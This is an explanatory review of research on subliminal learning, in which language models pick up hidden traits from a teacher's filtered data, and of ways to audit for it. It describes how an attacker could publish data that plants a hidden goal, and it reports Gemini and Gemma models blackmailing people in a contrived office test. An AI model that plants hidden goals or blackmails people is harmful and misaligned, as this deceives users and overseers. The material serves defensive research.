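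Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA trains a small addition to a frozen model, and its rank is the number of directions in which the addition can change each set of weights. They found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with an empty prompt. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 9%.

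Feng and colleagues dispute the first finding. Lower ranks need higher learning rates, and when they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and declined as rank increased. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. They reported each result at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer, so 87% is closer to a maximum than to a typical figure. Students with all their weights trained could also acquire a preference, but they needed far more data. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* likewise reports transfer without LoRA in a small Pythia model. "Artefact" is therefore too strong a word, but Nief and colleagues are right that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained.

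The researchers list the simplicity of the traits they tested, such as a favourite animal, as a limitation. Three of them later worked on *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026), which tests harder cases. In one, a teacher learned to count letters in lists of words and then answered 11,000 everyday instructions. The team removed prompts and answers related to letter counting or spelling. Training on the rest raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, scored 26.6%. When training updated only the attention weights of both teacher and student, the student scored 59.8%.

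A skill entirely new to the student was harder to transfer. The teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network. A student trained on the teacher's text learned the format of the answers, but its predictions were no better than always guessing the average. It acquired part of the skill only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step. Complex traits can pass subliminally, but so far students have fallen well short of their teachers, and some transfers required training on more than text.

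The practical risk depends on how often developers meet the condition. R1's distilled students don't meet it, because they started from Qwen and Llama models. It is more likely to hold inside a company, where one version of a model may write training data for another version built on the same base. Live Science quotes the *Nature* paper's warning that a model misaligned at any stage could pass the misalignment on to later versions through its data. There is no good estimate of how common this practice is, because outsiders seldom know which model wrote which part of a training set.

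Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer at the non-profit FAR.AI who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, told Live Science that an attacker could train a hidden goal into a model and publish useful-looking data written by it. Anyone who then fine-tuned the same base model on that data might give their own model the goal. If the attacker used a popular open model, victims with matching weights would be easy to find.

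### Why reading the data cannot certify a student

An inspector judges examples one at a time, while training adds up their effects. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), lecture notes from a course at MIT, describes each number sequence as slightly more probable, on average, under the instruction to love owls than without it. If the average difference in log probability were 0.02, a single sequence would be almost no evidence of the instruction, but over 10,000 sequences the differences would add up to 200, which is overwhelming evidence. To calculate that sum, the inspector would need the teacher's base model and would already have to suspect a preference for owls.

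Even a perfect reader couldn't tell from the data alone what a student would learn, because the same data can have different effects. Numbers from the GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed one student's favourite animal but not the Qwen student's. The cat-loving teacher's 25,800 sequences produced a strong preference or almost none, depending on which weights the trainer adjusted. An inspector would also need to know at least which model wrote the data, which model trained on it and how.

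Testing the student's behaviour helps, but the results depend on the questions. Feng and colleagues found that many Qwen students answered "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in stories and other everyday answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students based on five open models also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favourite, such as related animals. A test for one named trait may therefore miss part of the change.

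The student's weights may be a better place to look. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used the weights to identify the trait of nearly every student they tested, including traits that did not appear in the images generated with the student's help. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found that the gradients a dataset produces in a model can be correlated with the teacher's bias, so it might be possible to check a dataset before training on it. Both methods require access to a model's weights, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

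## The direction in activation space that carries the preference

A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher that prefers owls can come to prefer owls too, although people who read the numbers found no sign of owls in them. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this. In the most developed one, a single direction in the model's activations accounts for most of the preference, and an investigator can measure, add and remove that direction.

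### Numbers entangled with animals

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed an early explanation in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025). A language model computes a token's logit as the dot product of its last hidden state and that token's vector. The hidden state has thousands of entries, but the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the tokens' vectors can't all be at right angles to each other. Pushing the hidden state towards "owl" therefore also raises the logit of any token whose vector points partly the same way. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled.

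On this account, a teacher with a preference for owls gives "owl" a higher probability even while it writes numbers, which makes numbers entangled with "owl", such as 087, more likely too. A student that learns to write 087 more often also becomes more likely to write "owl".

To find entangled numbers, the researchers told Qwen 2.5 7B to love an animal, asked for its favourite, and checked which number was the most probable answer. In the reverse test, they told Qwen only that it loved the number 087, and "owl" rose to one of its five most likely answers. When they told it that it loved 23, the probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. This prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on numbers had worked for 7. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared more often in that animal's training data than in other animals' data.

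A defence based on this idea partly worked. Entangled numbers are usually improbable, so Zur and colleagues stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing tokens with a probability below 5%. The success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%, so improbable tokens don't explain all of the transfer.

The prompting results also don't show what kind of link exists between a number and an animal. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four possibilities: the two may rise and fall together in the outputs, their output vectors may be similar, the animal may be readable from a hidden state, or that state may control the answer. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that entanglement plays a causal role, but not the main one, when a preference passes through numbers.

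### Positions where teachers would disagree

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested entanglement more directly by leaving the entangled tokens out of the training data. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, students still acquired the preference. Schrodi and colleagues instead located the signal at "divergence tokens", the few positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. Nief and colleagues report that the transfer disappeared when Schrodi's team excluded these tokens from the training loss.

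Suppose one teacher prefers cats, another dogs and a third owls, and all three would write the same numbers at almost every position. At one position, the cat and owl teachers would write 654 and the dog teacher 655. At another, the cat and dog teachers would write 210 and the owl teacher 310. If a training set has 654 at the first position and 210 at the second, the first number rules out the dog teacher and the second rules out the owl teacher. The data then fits only the cat teacher, although neither number has anything to do with cats.

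This idea may explain why new data helps more than repetition. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026), Lawrence Feng reports that at higher LoRA ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 sequences produced less transfer than two passes through 25,800. Repetition adds no new divergence tokens, so it can't rule out any more candidate traits.

One of Nief and colleagues' results also fits divergence tokens better than rare entangled numbers. They found that a preference for cats transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, and so never drew an unlikely number by chance. But a preference for eagles transferred better with more random sampling.

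Both explanations cover where the signal is in the data, but not how learning to write 654 instead of 655 changes a model's answer to a question about animals. Entanglement alone would make "cat" more likely in general, but a student that has learned to prefer cats never answers "cat" when someone asks for its least favourite animal.

### Turning the prompt into a vector

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026), Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and colleagues argue that the instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations. They argue that the student learns to add a similar vector to its own activations.

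Their main experiments followed Cloud and colleagues' procedure with Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, using system prompts for a love of cats and several other traits. After the usual format filter, a language model checked the numbers for hidden references, such as 9 for a cat's nine lives. They fine-tuned each student on 10,000 of the remaining samples using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), then tested it with 50 questions about the trait.

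In LoRA, the small addition to a model's frozen weights, W₀, is the product of two narrow tables, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B A

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is the rank, and α sets the size of the addition. A 3,584-by-3,584 table has about 12.8 million entries, but at rank 8, which Blank and colleagues used, B and A together have only 57,344. At rank 1, the addition can only push a layer's output along one line, by an amount that depends on the input. If that amount is roughly the same for every input, the addition works like a steering vector.

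The researchers measured two vectors. In the formulas below, h is a model's residual stream, x is a number prompt, and "reference" is the model before fine-tuning. Both vectors are averages over many prompts, taken at the marker that opens the model's reply:

v_teacher = average of [h_reference(trait prompt, x) − h_reference(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_reference(neutral prompt, x)]

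The teacher vector is the shift that the trait prompt causes in a model with unchanged weights. The student vector is the shift that fine-tuning causes when the prompt stays neutral. Their cosine similarity is:

similarity = (v_teacher · v_student) / (|v_teacher| × |v_student|)

If the prompt shifted two activations by 3 and 1, and training shifted them by 2 and 1, the cosine similarity between the two shifts would be 7 / (3.16 × 2.24), or 0.99. Cosine similarity ignores length, so training could shift a student's activations in the right direction but not far enough to change its answers.

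During the first 1,000 training steps, the similarity rose steadily for every trait. In control students, which trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, it stayed at about 0.1. Teacher vectors for different traits might resemble one another because they all come from number prompts, so Blank and colleagues also subtracted the part the traits had in common. Each student vector still closely matched its own teacher vector, and its similarity to other traits' vectors was typically near zero.

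### Adding and removing the vectors

High similarity doesn't show that the vectors cause the preference, so Blank and colleagues intervened on each one. They added the vector where the trait was absent to test whether it was sufficient, and removed it where the trait was present to test whether it was necessary.

| Vector | Result of adding it | Result of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Student vector | The untrained model expressed the trait much more often | The student lost over half of its trait-related behaviour |
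| Teacher vector, during data generation | A student trained on the numbers acquired the trait, with no trait prompt involved | A student trained on the numbers acquired almost none of the trait, despite the prompt |

For the student vector, "removing" meant replacing only the student's component along it. If u is the student vector scaled to length 1, the new activations are:

h_new = h_student − (h_student · u) u + (h_reference · u) u

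This undoes what fine-tuning changed along u and leaves every other direction unchanged. Setting the component to zero instead could have pushed the activations outside their normal range.

The results held when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text, and in several LoRA configurations. They also held when the teacher learned its preference for cats from 400 questions and answers instead of a prompt. That teacher's student named the cat only 19.2% of the time, but adding the student vector to the untrained model produced 58% of that preference, and removing the vector from the student eliminated more than 80% of the preference.

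Nief and colleagues found independent evidence for a single direction. At ranks below 64, the strongest direction in the LoRA addition alone recovered most of the effect. Applying the addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt also recovered most of the effect, while applying it everywhere else recovered very little.

For Qwen, however, adding the student vector to the untrained model didn't fully reproduce the student's preference for cats, and removing it from the student didn't fully eliminate that preference. When Qwen predicted the teacher's numbers without the trait prompt, adding the teacher vector at one position lowered the loss per token from 0.727 to 0.682, about 32% of the improvement that the prompt itself produced. Blank and colleagues chose the layer and strength of the vectors separately for different tests, so a random direction chosen by an equally thorough search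 would have been a useful control.

### Why meaningless numbers can pass on a meaning

To see whether students learn vectors in general, Blank and colleagues replaced the teacher's system prompt with a steering vector. Some vectors represented happiness, pirate speech or Shakespearean language, while others were random. Students learned all the directions, including the random ones, but only vectors that had a clear effect on ordinary text changed the students' ordinary text.

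This suggests an answer to the owl puzzle. Adding a vector to a model's activations has many effects at once. A vector that makes the model talk about cats when the subject is animals also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A filter removes the talk about cats but leaves the altered numbers. The student learns the vector because adding it makes those numbers easier to predict, and so it also learns the preference for cats.

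The same process can transfer an entire way of speaking. After training on numbers from a teacher told to be a pirate, a student described its typical day as "plundering, drinking, map-reading, and womanizing".

If this account is right, a trait should transfer only when a vector can produce it. Blank and colleagues tested this with 16 animals. For each one, they measured how often the untrained Qwen named the animal when steered with the teacher vector and how often a trained student named it, and found a correlation of 0.752 between the two rates. Steering never made Qwen name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those preferences transferred. Peacocks were an exception at first, because steering worked but two passes of training did not. After ten passes, the student preferred peacocks about as often as the steered model did.

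Blank and colleagues conclude that students don't learn prompts that a steering vector approximates badly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Nathan Hu, Sanmi Koyejo and Christopher Potts, September 2026) suggests that this depends partly on how the student trains. Two Llama models hardly changed after standard training on their teachers' numbers, but both acquired their teachers' preferences when the researchers added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors. A failed transfer therefore doesn't show that the data lacked the trait.

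#### Transfer between models

Blank and colleagues explain the failure of transfer between different models in a similar way. Each model represents concepts along its own directions, so the changes that a vector causes in one model's numbers don't point to the corresponding vector in another. They trained Qwen 2.5 students of five sizes on numbers from the 7B teacher:

| Student | Named the cat before training | Named the cat after training |
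|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Only the student that shared the teacher's weights acquired the preference. Transfer between Qwen and OLMo also failed in both directions. In a more direct test, the researchers checked whether steering a model with its own vectors helped it predict another model's output. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. Steering did help the chat and reasoning versions of OLMo 3 7B predict each other's output, though less for numbers than for ordinary text. These results fit the explanation, but similar results would follow from any account in which transfer depends on shared weights.

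### The optimiser and the rank

The data pushes the student only weakly towards the teacher vector. Blank and colleagues found that whether this push had any effect depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every weight's gradient by the same learning rate. Adam also divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. If one weight has a gradient of 10 and another 0.01, SGD moves the first 1,000 times as far, while Adam moves both by similar amounts.

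Students trained with Adam acquired the preference, but those trained with SGD did not, even when they reached a similar loss. The researchers traced this difference to a small share of LoRA weights whose very large gradients dominated SGD's steps. When they froze those weights and gave all the others one common scale, the preference transferred. Adam therefore seems to help mainly by preventing a few weights from dominating the updates.

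They have no deeper explanation, and the finding does not always hold. They report that Nief and colleagues got SGD to work by tuning its settings, though they couldn't reproduce this themselves. SGD also worked in the small digit classifier from the previous section. That network may involve another mechanism, because the student's accuracy stayed near chance when it could learn only constant shifts, the equivalent of a steering vector.

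In Blank and colleagues' experiments, the preference transferred only under low-rank training (LoRA). When they trained all the weights, students still learned steering vectors to some extent but didn't acquire the preferences that prompted teachers had passed on to LoRA students. This limit is probably due more to the amount and variety of data than to a general rule. Feng trained all the weights on up to a million examples, and owl and dog preferences transferred. He also found that Blank and colleagues had used the same random seed for each of about 30,000 requests, which made their data less varied. In their data, the first number in each reply had an entropy of 6.7 bits, equivalent to about 100 equally likely values, compared with 9.6 bits, or nearly 800 values, in Feng's.

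### Why it takes so many numbers

A vector in Qwen's residual stream has only 3,584 entries, so it's not obvious why a student should need thousands of sequences to learn one. The data may contain too little information about the trait, or enough information but too much noise. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations with an experiment in which they knew the right answer.

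The researchers added a known steering vector for an animal to Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B and had the steered models write numbers. Each student was the same model as its teacher, with frozen weights and one trainable vector that started at zero. One group of students trained on the teacher's tokens (hard targets). The other trained on the same text but learned to match the teacher's full probability distribution at each position (soft targets).

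Students trained on soft targets recovered the teacher's vector almost perfectly from a few hundred sequences, while those trained on hard targets fell well short even with tens of thousands. So a few hundred sequences contain enough information, and the obstacle is the noise from representing each distribution by a single sampled token. But the first training step pointed in almost the same direction with either kind of target, and that direction matched the teacher's vector poorly.

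Chen and colleagues explain both findings with one approximate equation. If Δ is the teacher's vector and s is the student's current one, the direction of a training step is:

step ∝ F (Δ − s) − noise

The Fisher matrix, F, describes how strongly a small change in each direction of activation space alters the probabilities of the numbers. It has the same role as JᵀJ in Cloud and colleagues' theorem. The theorem guarantees that the first step doesn't point away from the teacher, but F can still make it point far from the direction toward the teacher, because F gives little weight to directions that hardly affect the numbers.

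For example, a vector might have two components, both equal to 1. Component A affects the numbers strongly (λ = 1), and component B affects them weakly (λ = 0.01). After n training tokens, the typical error in each component is 1/√(nλ).

| Component | Teacher's value | After one step, learning rate 1 | Final error, 100 tokens | Final error, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
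| B | 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |

The first step finds A and almost entirely misses B, whichever kind of target the student uses. Further steps slowly recover B, which reaches 0.63 after 100 steps if there is no noise. Recovering B is an inverse problem, which means recovering a signal that has passed through a known distortion. Correcting for B's weak effect also magnifies the noise in the estimate of B. With 100 tokens, the final error in B is as large as B itself, and with 10,000 it is a tenth of that.

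The theory predicts that a student trained on hard targets will improve for a while and then get worse, and that more data will delay the turning point. In the experiment, the student was best after 100 updates with 500 sequences, 190 with 1,000, 330 with 2,000, 560 with 4,000 and 880 with 8,000. With 500 sequences, the error after 1,000 updates was 2.756, where a student that had learned nothing would score 1. New replies to the same 500 prompts helped as much as new prompts did, which also supports the noise explanation.

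The match with ordinary subliminal learning is still unproven, because Chen and colleagues trained a single vector instead of LoRA weights, and their teachers had no trait prompt. Their students learned with plain SGD, so Adam isn't necessary when there are no LoRA weights of very different scales. If the result extends to ordinary students, distilling from a teacher's full probabilities could pass on a hidden trait with much less data than distilling from its text alone.

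### What an auditor could measure

An auditor can use these vectors to test for a hidden preference without relying on the student's self-reports. The auditor would write a prompt for the suspected trait, compute the teacher vector, and compare it with the shift between the student and the model it started from. Control students, trained on neutral data, would show how much similarity to expect by chance.

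This method requires the weights of both models and a guess at the trait, so an auditor who suspects a love of cats will not compute the vector for a hidden political bias. Nief and colleagues found that the effect often depends on the system prompt used in training, so an auditor who measures the student under a different prompt might see little of it.

The student vector can be computed without guessing the hidden trait, but someone still has to interpret it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts cite work by Minder and colleagues in which the changes in a student's activations clearly reflected the hidden trait.

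Hu and his co-authors removed the guess by examining the training data instead of the student. Their method, SALVE, relies on the fact that numbers written under a particular system prompt are, on average, easiest to predict under that same prompt. For any candidate prompt s, with s* as the true one:

expected loss(s) = constant + KL(model with s* ‖ model with s)

The divergence is zero when s is the true prompt, so in principle an investigator could find the prompt by searching for the text with the lowest loss. No one can try every text, so SALVE first trains 128 artificial token vectors in place of the system prompt. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The model writes its answer one sentence at a time, and after each sentence SALVE keeps the four versions that best predict the data.

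The researchers ran SALVE five times on each of four sets of numbers, from teachers with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". An earlier method of the same type succeeded in 7 runs, and seven other methods, including one that used GPT-5.4 mini to propose prompts, never succeeded. Average loss was 0.523 with no prompt, 0.437 with SALVE's prompts and 0.410 with the true prompt, so SALVE closed about three quarters of the gap between no prompt and the true one.

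SALVE also worked when the researchers diluted the data with unrelated numbers, as long as enough of the original data remained to change a student's behaviour. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a text that named the animal but rejected it because a more generic prompt predicted the data better. A trait that came from fine-tuning might be hard to find for the same reason, since a short text can't always describe what a change in the weights does.

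In a more realistic test, Hu and his co-authors started with 740,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, of the kind developers use to train assistants. They selected 25,000 pairs that looked ordinary but made several models more sycophantic, and another 25,000 that made them more misaligned. For almost every model, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt from which a language model could infer the trait. This almost never happened with randomly chosen pairs.

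An auditor can use SALVE before any student exists, but needs the training data and the weights of a suitable model. A positive result doesn't show that a student will acquire the trait, because SALVE also identified the animals from data that had barely changed the Llama students. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that there is still no reliable way to predict which traits a given training process will transfer.

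## Gemini traits that survive the filtering of training data

A developer can try to keep a student model from learning a teacher's bad habit by deleting the completions that show the habit and training on the rest. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported that this often works poorly on Gemini, the company's family of models. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* is an informal research update and has not been peer reviewed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the stage where a base model learns to imitate written answers. When another model wrote those answers, SFT is text distillation.

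According to Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the previous post in the series, versions of Gemini with only general training and SFT scored much like the production models on a range of safety tests. One reader objected that this might only mean that Google's later reinforcement learning did little for safety. Either way, a trait that Gemini has after SFT may well reach its users, so the team had a reason to study this stage. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list both posts under a programme that tries to get its results into production Gemini models.

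### Three traits and seven explanations

The team chose three traits that Gemini has after SFT and some other models lack. A language model graded the replies for each.

- **Negative emotion.** The test repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong. The score is the average intensity of negative emotion in its replies, from 0 to 10.
- **Date confusion.** The model has to summarise documents dated 2026, in 800 prompts. The score is the percentage of replies in which it doubts, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year really is 2026.
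- **Blackmail.** In a contrived test adapted from one by Anthropic, the model works as an office assistant and comes across compromising information that it could use as leverage. The score is the percentage of runs in which it blackmails someone.

The team listed seven reasons why a trait might survive filtering:

1. The filter misses very mild examples, and the student generalises from them to stronger ones.
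2. The student picks up the trait through subliminal learning.
3. The base model has already read about Gemini. Once SFT teaches it that it is Gemini, it takes on the rest of what it has read.
4. The student works out from the remaining completions what sort of assistant would write them, and that sort of assistant also has the trait.
5. The prompts don't cover the situation in the test, so the student falls back on habits from general training.
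6. Some prompts cause odd generalisation whatever the answers are. A student trained only on trick questions might behave strangely even if every answer were perfect.
7. General training has fixed the trait so firmly that any SFT data would produce it.

A stricter filter would help with the first of these but with few of the others. If the seventh were true, changing the SFT data would be pointless.

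### Keeping the prompts and changing the teacher

To narrow the list, the team used a method it calls post-training diffing, which needs two training pipelines with different base models, prompts and completions, only one of which produces the trait. Gemini 3 Flash's pipeline produced it, and the pipeline of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, didn't. The team trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on Olmo's prompts and varied only the source of the completions.

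| Completions on Olmo's prompts | What it means if the trait appears |
|---|---|
| Olmo's own training data | General training fixed the trait, or the prompts leave the behaviour open |
| Written by a Gemini model | Gemini's SFT prompts aren't needed to produce the trait |
| A mixture of the two | The completions taken from Gemini are enough to produce it |

If the trait appears only in the second case, the completions must have caused it, because the student and the prompts are the same in both.

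The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and made four training sets. One kept the completions Olmo had trained on, which came from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For the other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each answered every prompt once. Kimi and GLM are open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the student trained on Gemini's completions, but not when it trained on Olmo's. The results for Kimi and GLM fit the same pattern, so the difference isn't peculiar to the Olmo completions. Across the three single teachers, students tended to score higher when their teachers did. These results rule out the seventh explanation for these two traits. The prompts never changed, so the fifth and sixth are also unlikely to be full explanations.

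The blackmail comparison has a complication, because Olmo 3 almost never notices that it could blackmail anyone. Its clean record probably reflects a lack of ability. The score is a product of two rates:

blackmail rate = share of runs in which the model notices the opportunity × share of those in which it takes it

Gemini 3 Flash noticed the opportunity for blackmail slightly less often after training on Olmo's data than after other training. When it did notice, it also blackmailed less often than after any other training, so Olmo's completions had affected more than just its ability to spot the opportunity.

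Negative emotion behaved differently, falling when the team replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's. The choice of teacher then made no significant difference. The cause therefore seems to involve Gemini's SFT prompts, which may leave the model's reaction to criticism unspecified or include tasks on which the teacher expressed frustration. The base model also matters, since Olmo's base model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on Olmo data. The team did not pursue this trait further.

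### Replacing completions and deleting them

Next, the team randomly mixed Gemini's completions with Olmo's in various proportions. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Blackmail was noisier and needed fewer Gemini completions. The team counts this as mild evidence for the persona-based explanations, though a smooth rise would also follow if each completion pushed the student slightly towards the trait.

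In the more informative experiments, the team changed selected prompts. They used a language model to find 734 prompts where the Gemini or Olmo completion mentioned a date, and 540 where either completion involved roleplay. They trained four students for each set. The table shows the results for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the roleplay prompts, and the two sets of results were the same.

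| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's completions | Olmo's completions | Present |
| Olmo's completions | Gemini's completions | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's completions | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's completions | Absent |

Replacing Gemini's completions on about 7% of the prompts removed date confusion, but deleting those prompts had almost no effect. Replacing the completions on 5% of the prompts removed blackmail, and deleting those prompts also did almost nothing. The team had the same problem earlier when it filtered negative emotion out of Gemini's SFT data.

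The team calls these sets both sufficient and necessary. The first row supports "sufficient", but the third contradicts the ordinary meaning of "necessary", since the student acquired the trait without any Gemini completions from the set. Replacement removes Gemini's treatment of dates and also gives the student 734 examples of another model's treatment, while deletion only removes Gemini's. With the date prompts deleted, the student has no direct examples of how to handle a document from 2026, and the other 9,266 completions all come from Gemini. The student then apparently handles such a document as Gemini would. The team describes this as adjacent behaviour leaking in to fill the gap, and doesn't know whether the student picks up a persona or generalises from milder examples.

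Developers should therefore supply good answers to the relevant prompts instead of removing those prompts, but to do this they need to know which prompts are relevant. A developer could easily guess that prompts about dates are linked to date confusion, but would be less likely to guess that roleplay prompts are linked to blackmail.

The team also tried three other sets: 210 prompts that either model refused, 89 refusals from the WildGuardMix safety prompts, and 2,327 prompts where a completion mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. None of them affected date confusion more than their size would predict. Almost all affected the blackmail rate, especially when the training data was Olmo's completions except for a few of Gemini's. Using Gemini's completions on just the 89 safety prompts, less than 1% of the data, raised the blackmail rate.

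This makes the team's account of blackmail less convincing than its account of date confusion. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play roles, and that the student inherits this tendency. But if nearly every set of prompts changes the score, the roleplay prompts may not be special. Blackmail was also the noisier measure, and with several sets and several runs for each, some large changes could be due to chance. The team chose most of the sets by guessing, so it may have missed a better one. Automated raters both selected the prompts and scored the students, and a rater that confuses roleplay with threats could create part of the link. The experiments narrow the cause to the teacher's completions, and in one case to completions about dates, but the team acknowledges that it hasn't found which examples or features of the data let the traits survive filtering.

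### Why estimating the influence of examples can miss the cause

The usual way to trace a behaviour to its source is training data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples contributed to it. If B is the student's score for a trait and S is a set of examples, attribution and the swap measure different quantities:

influence of S = B(all data) − B(all data without S)

effect of a swap = B(S answered by teacher 1) − B(S answered by teacher 2)

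Suppose a student acquires a trait whenever at least 1,000 of its training examples carry some signal, and 5,000 of them do. Removing any one example, or any 734, changes nothing, so every estimated influence is zero even though the signal in those 5,000 examples is the whole cause. Attribution works well when a behaviour depends on a few examples, but badly when many different subsets would be enough to produce it. Replacing all 5,000 with other examples that use the same prompts keeps the training set the same size, so the student doesn't overfit a small remainder. Replacement also changes the student more than deletion does, which makes the effect easier to detect. The team compares this to activation patching, which replaces activations instead of deleting them.

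In a companion study, *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested attribution directly. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 25,000 SFT examples and looked at seven behaviours, including bold text, a liberal lean, refusals and telling users that their feelings are valid. Josh Engels, who posted the Gemini study, and Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, supervised the work, so it is not an independent check.

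The researchers ranked the examples with four kinds of method. The first used a language model to judge each text, the second applied a probe (a simple classifier) to the model's activations, the third compared how activations shifted during training, and the fourth, EK-FAC, estimated influence from gradients. They first checked the methods on a case with a known cause. Training on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations made the model give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. For each method, the researchers then removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest.

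| Method | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

The judge and the probe nearly eliminated the problem, but not for the seven ordinary behaviours. For those, removing the 10% of examples ranked highest for a behaviour was generally no better than removing a random 10%, and removing 25% helped little more. For example, only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the top 10% for that behaviour did not make the model write "your feelings are valid" less often. The exception was refusal, which filtering did reduce, and adding the removed examples to a training set of coding problems brought it back.

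Training on coding problems alone produced most of the other behaviours too. Rosser and Lee think the model had already learned these habits before SFT as parts of a typical assistant character, and that almost any assistant data brings them out. Olmo had seen plenty of such data in an earlier training stage. When they started from a checkpoint without that stage, filtering worked somewhat better, which fits this explanation, but still less well than they expected. Their result concerns habits common to many chatbots. Date confusion differs because the same Gemini base model had it or lacked it depending on the teacher.

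### The same experiment with open models

Outsiders can't repeat the Gemini experiments, because the base model isn't public. A follow-up from July 2026 therefore used open models and 20,000 prompts drawn from the same kinds of data as Olmo's SFT set. Each student and its teacher came from different model families.

In the test for negative emotion, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B, a Google model prone to despair under criticism, and the student was a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 base model. A rater removed every completion with any trace of negative emotion, about 1,000 of them, but the student still averaged 0.68 on the 10-point scale. Combining several passes of the rater removed nearly twice as many completions but lowered the average only to 0.63, a drop within the variation between training runs. Both averages were clearly higher than that of a control student whose teacher was Llama. The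 trait was much milder in the students than in Gemma, and most of the emotional replies scored only 1 or 2.

For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of the test. The trait did not pass to the Qwen base model at all, but it did pass to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which had already been trained as an assistant.

| Nemotron's training data | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
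| No further training | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's completions | 25.8% |
| 844 roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Qwen's answers to the 844 roleplay prompts | 8.7% |

This closely matches the pattern in the Gemini study. The 25.8% figure comes from a total of 450 tests across three training runs. The replacement did not remove the trait completely, since Qwen itself blackmailed in only 2% of its tests.

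The third trait was censorship. The teacher, Qwen 3.5 9B, denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. The student, a small Llama base model, denied about 1% before training and 35% afterwards, even after removing the completions that a classifier flagged as sensitive for China. The classifier flagged only four of 20,000 completions, so filtering by topic removed almost nothing. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma lowered the rate to about 5%, while adding the same questions with Qwen's answers raised it to 48%. The classifier may have looked for too narrow a subject. Early work by other researchers suggests that completions about politics in general could be responsible, in which case a better filter might still work.

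The Gemini study's clearest results are for date confusion, but that trait has no such replication. In a preliminary check, none of the Gemma and Gemini 2.5 models showed it. Gemini 3 Flash itself didn't show it either in 64 attempts, so the check may have been too small or too easy to reveal the trait.

### Whether this is subliminal learning

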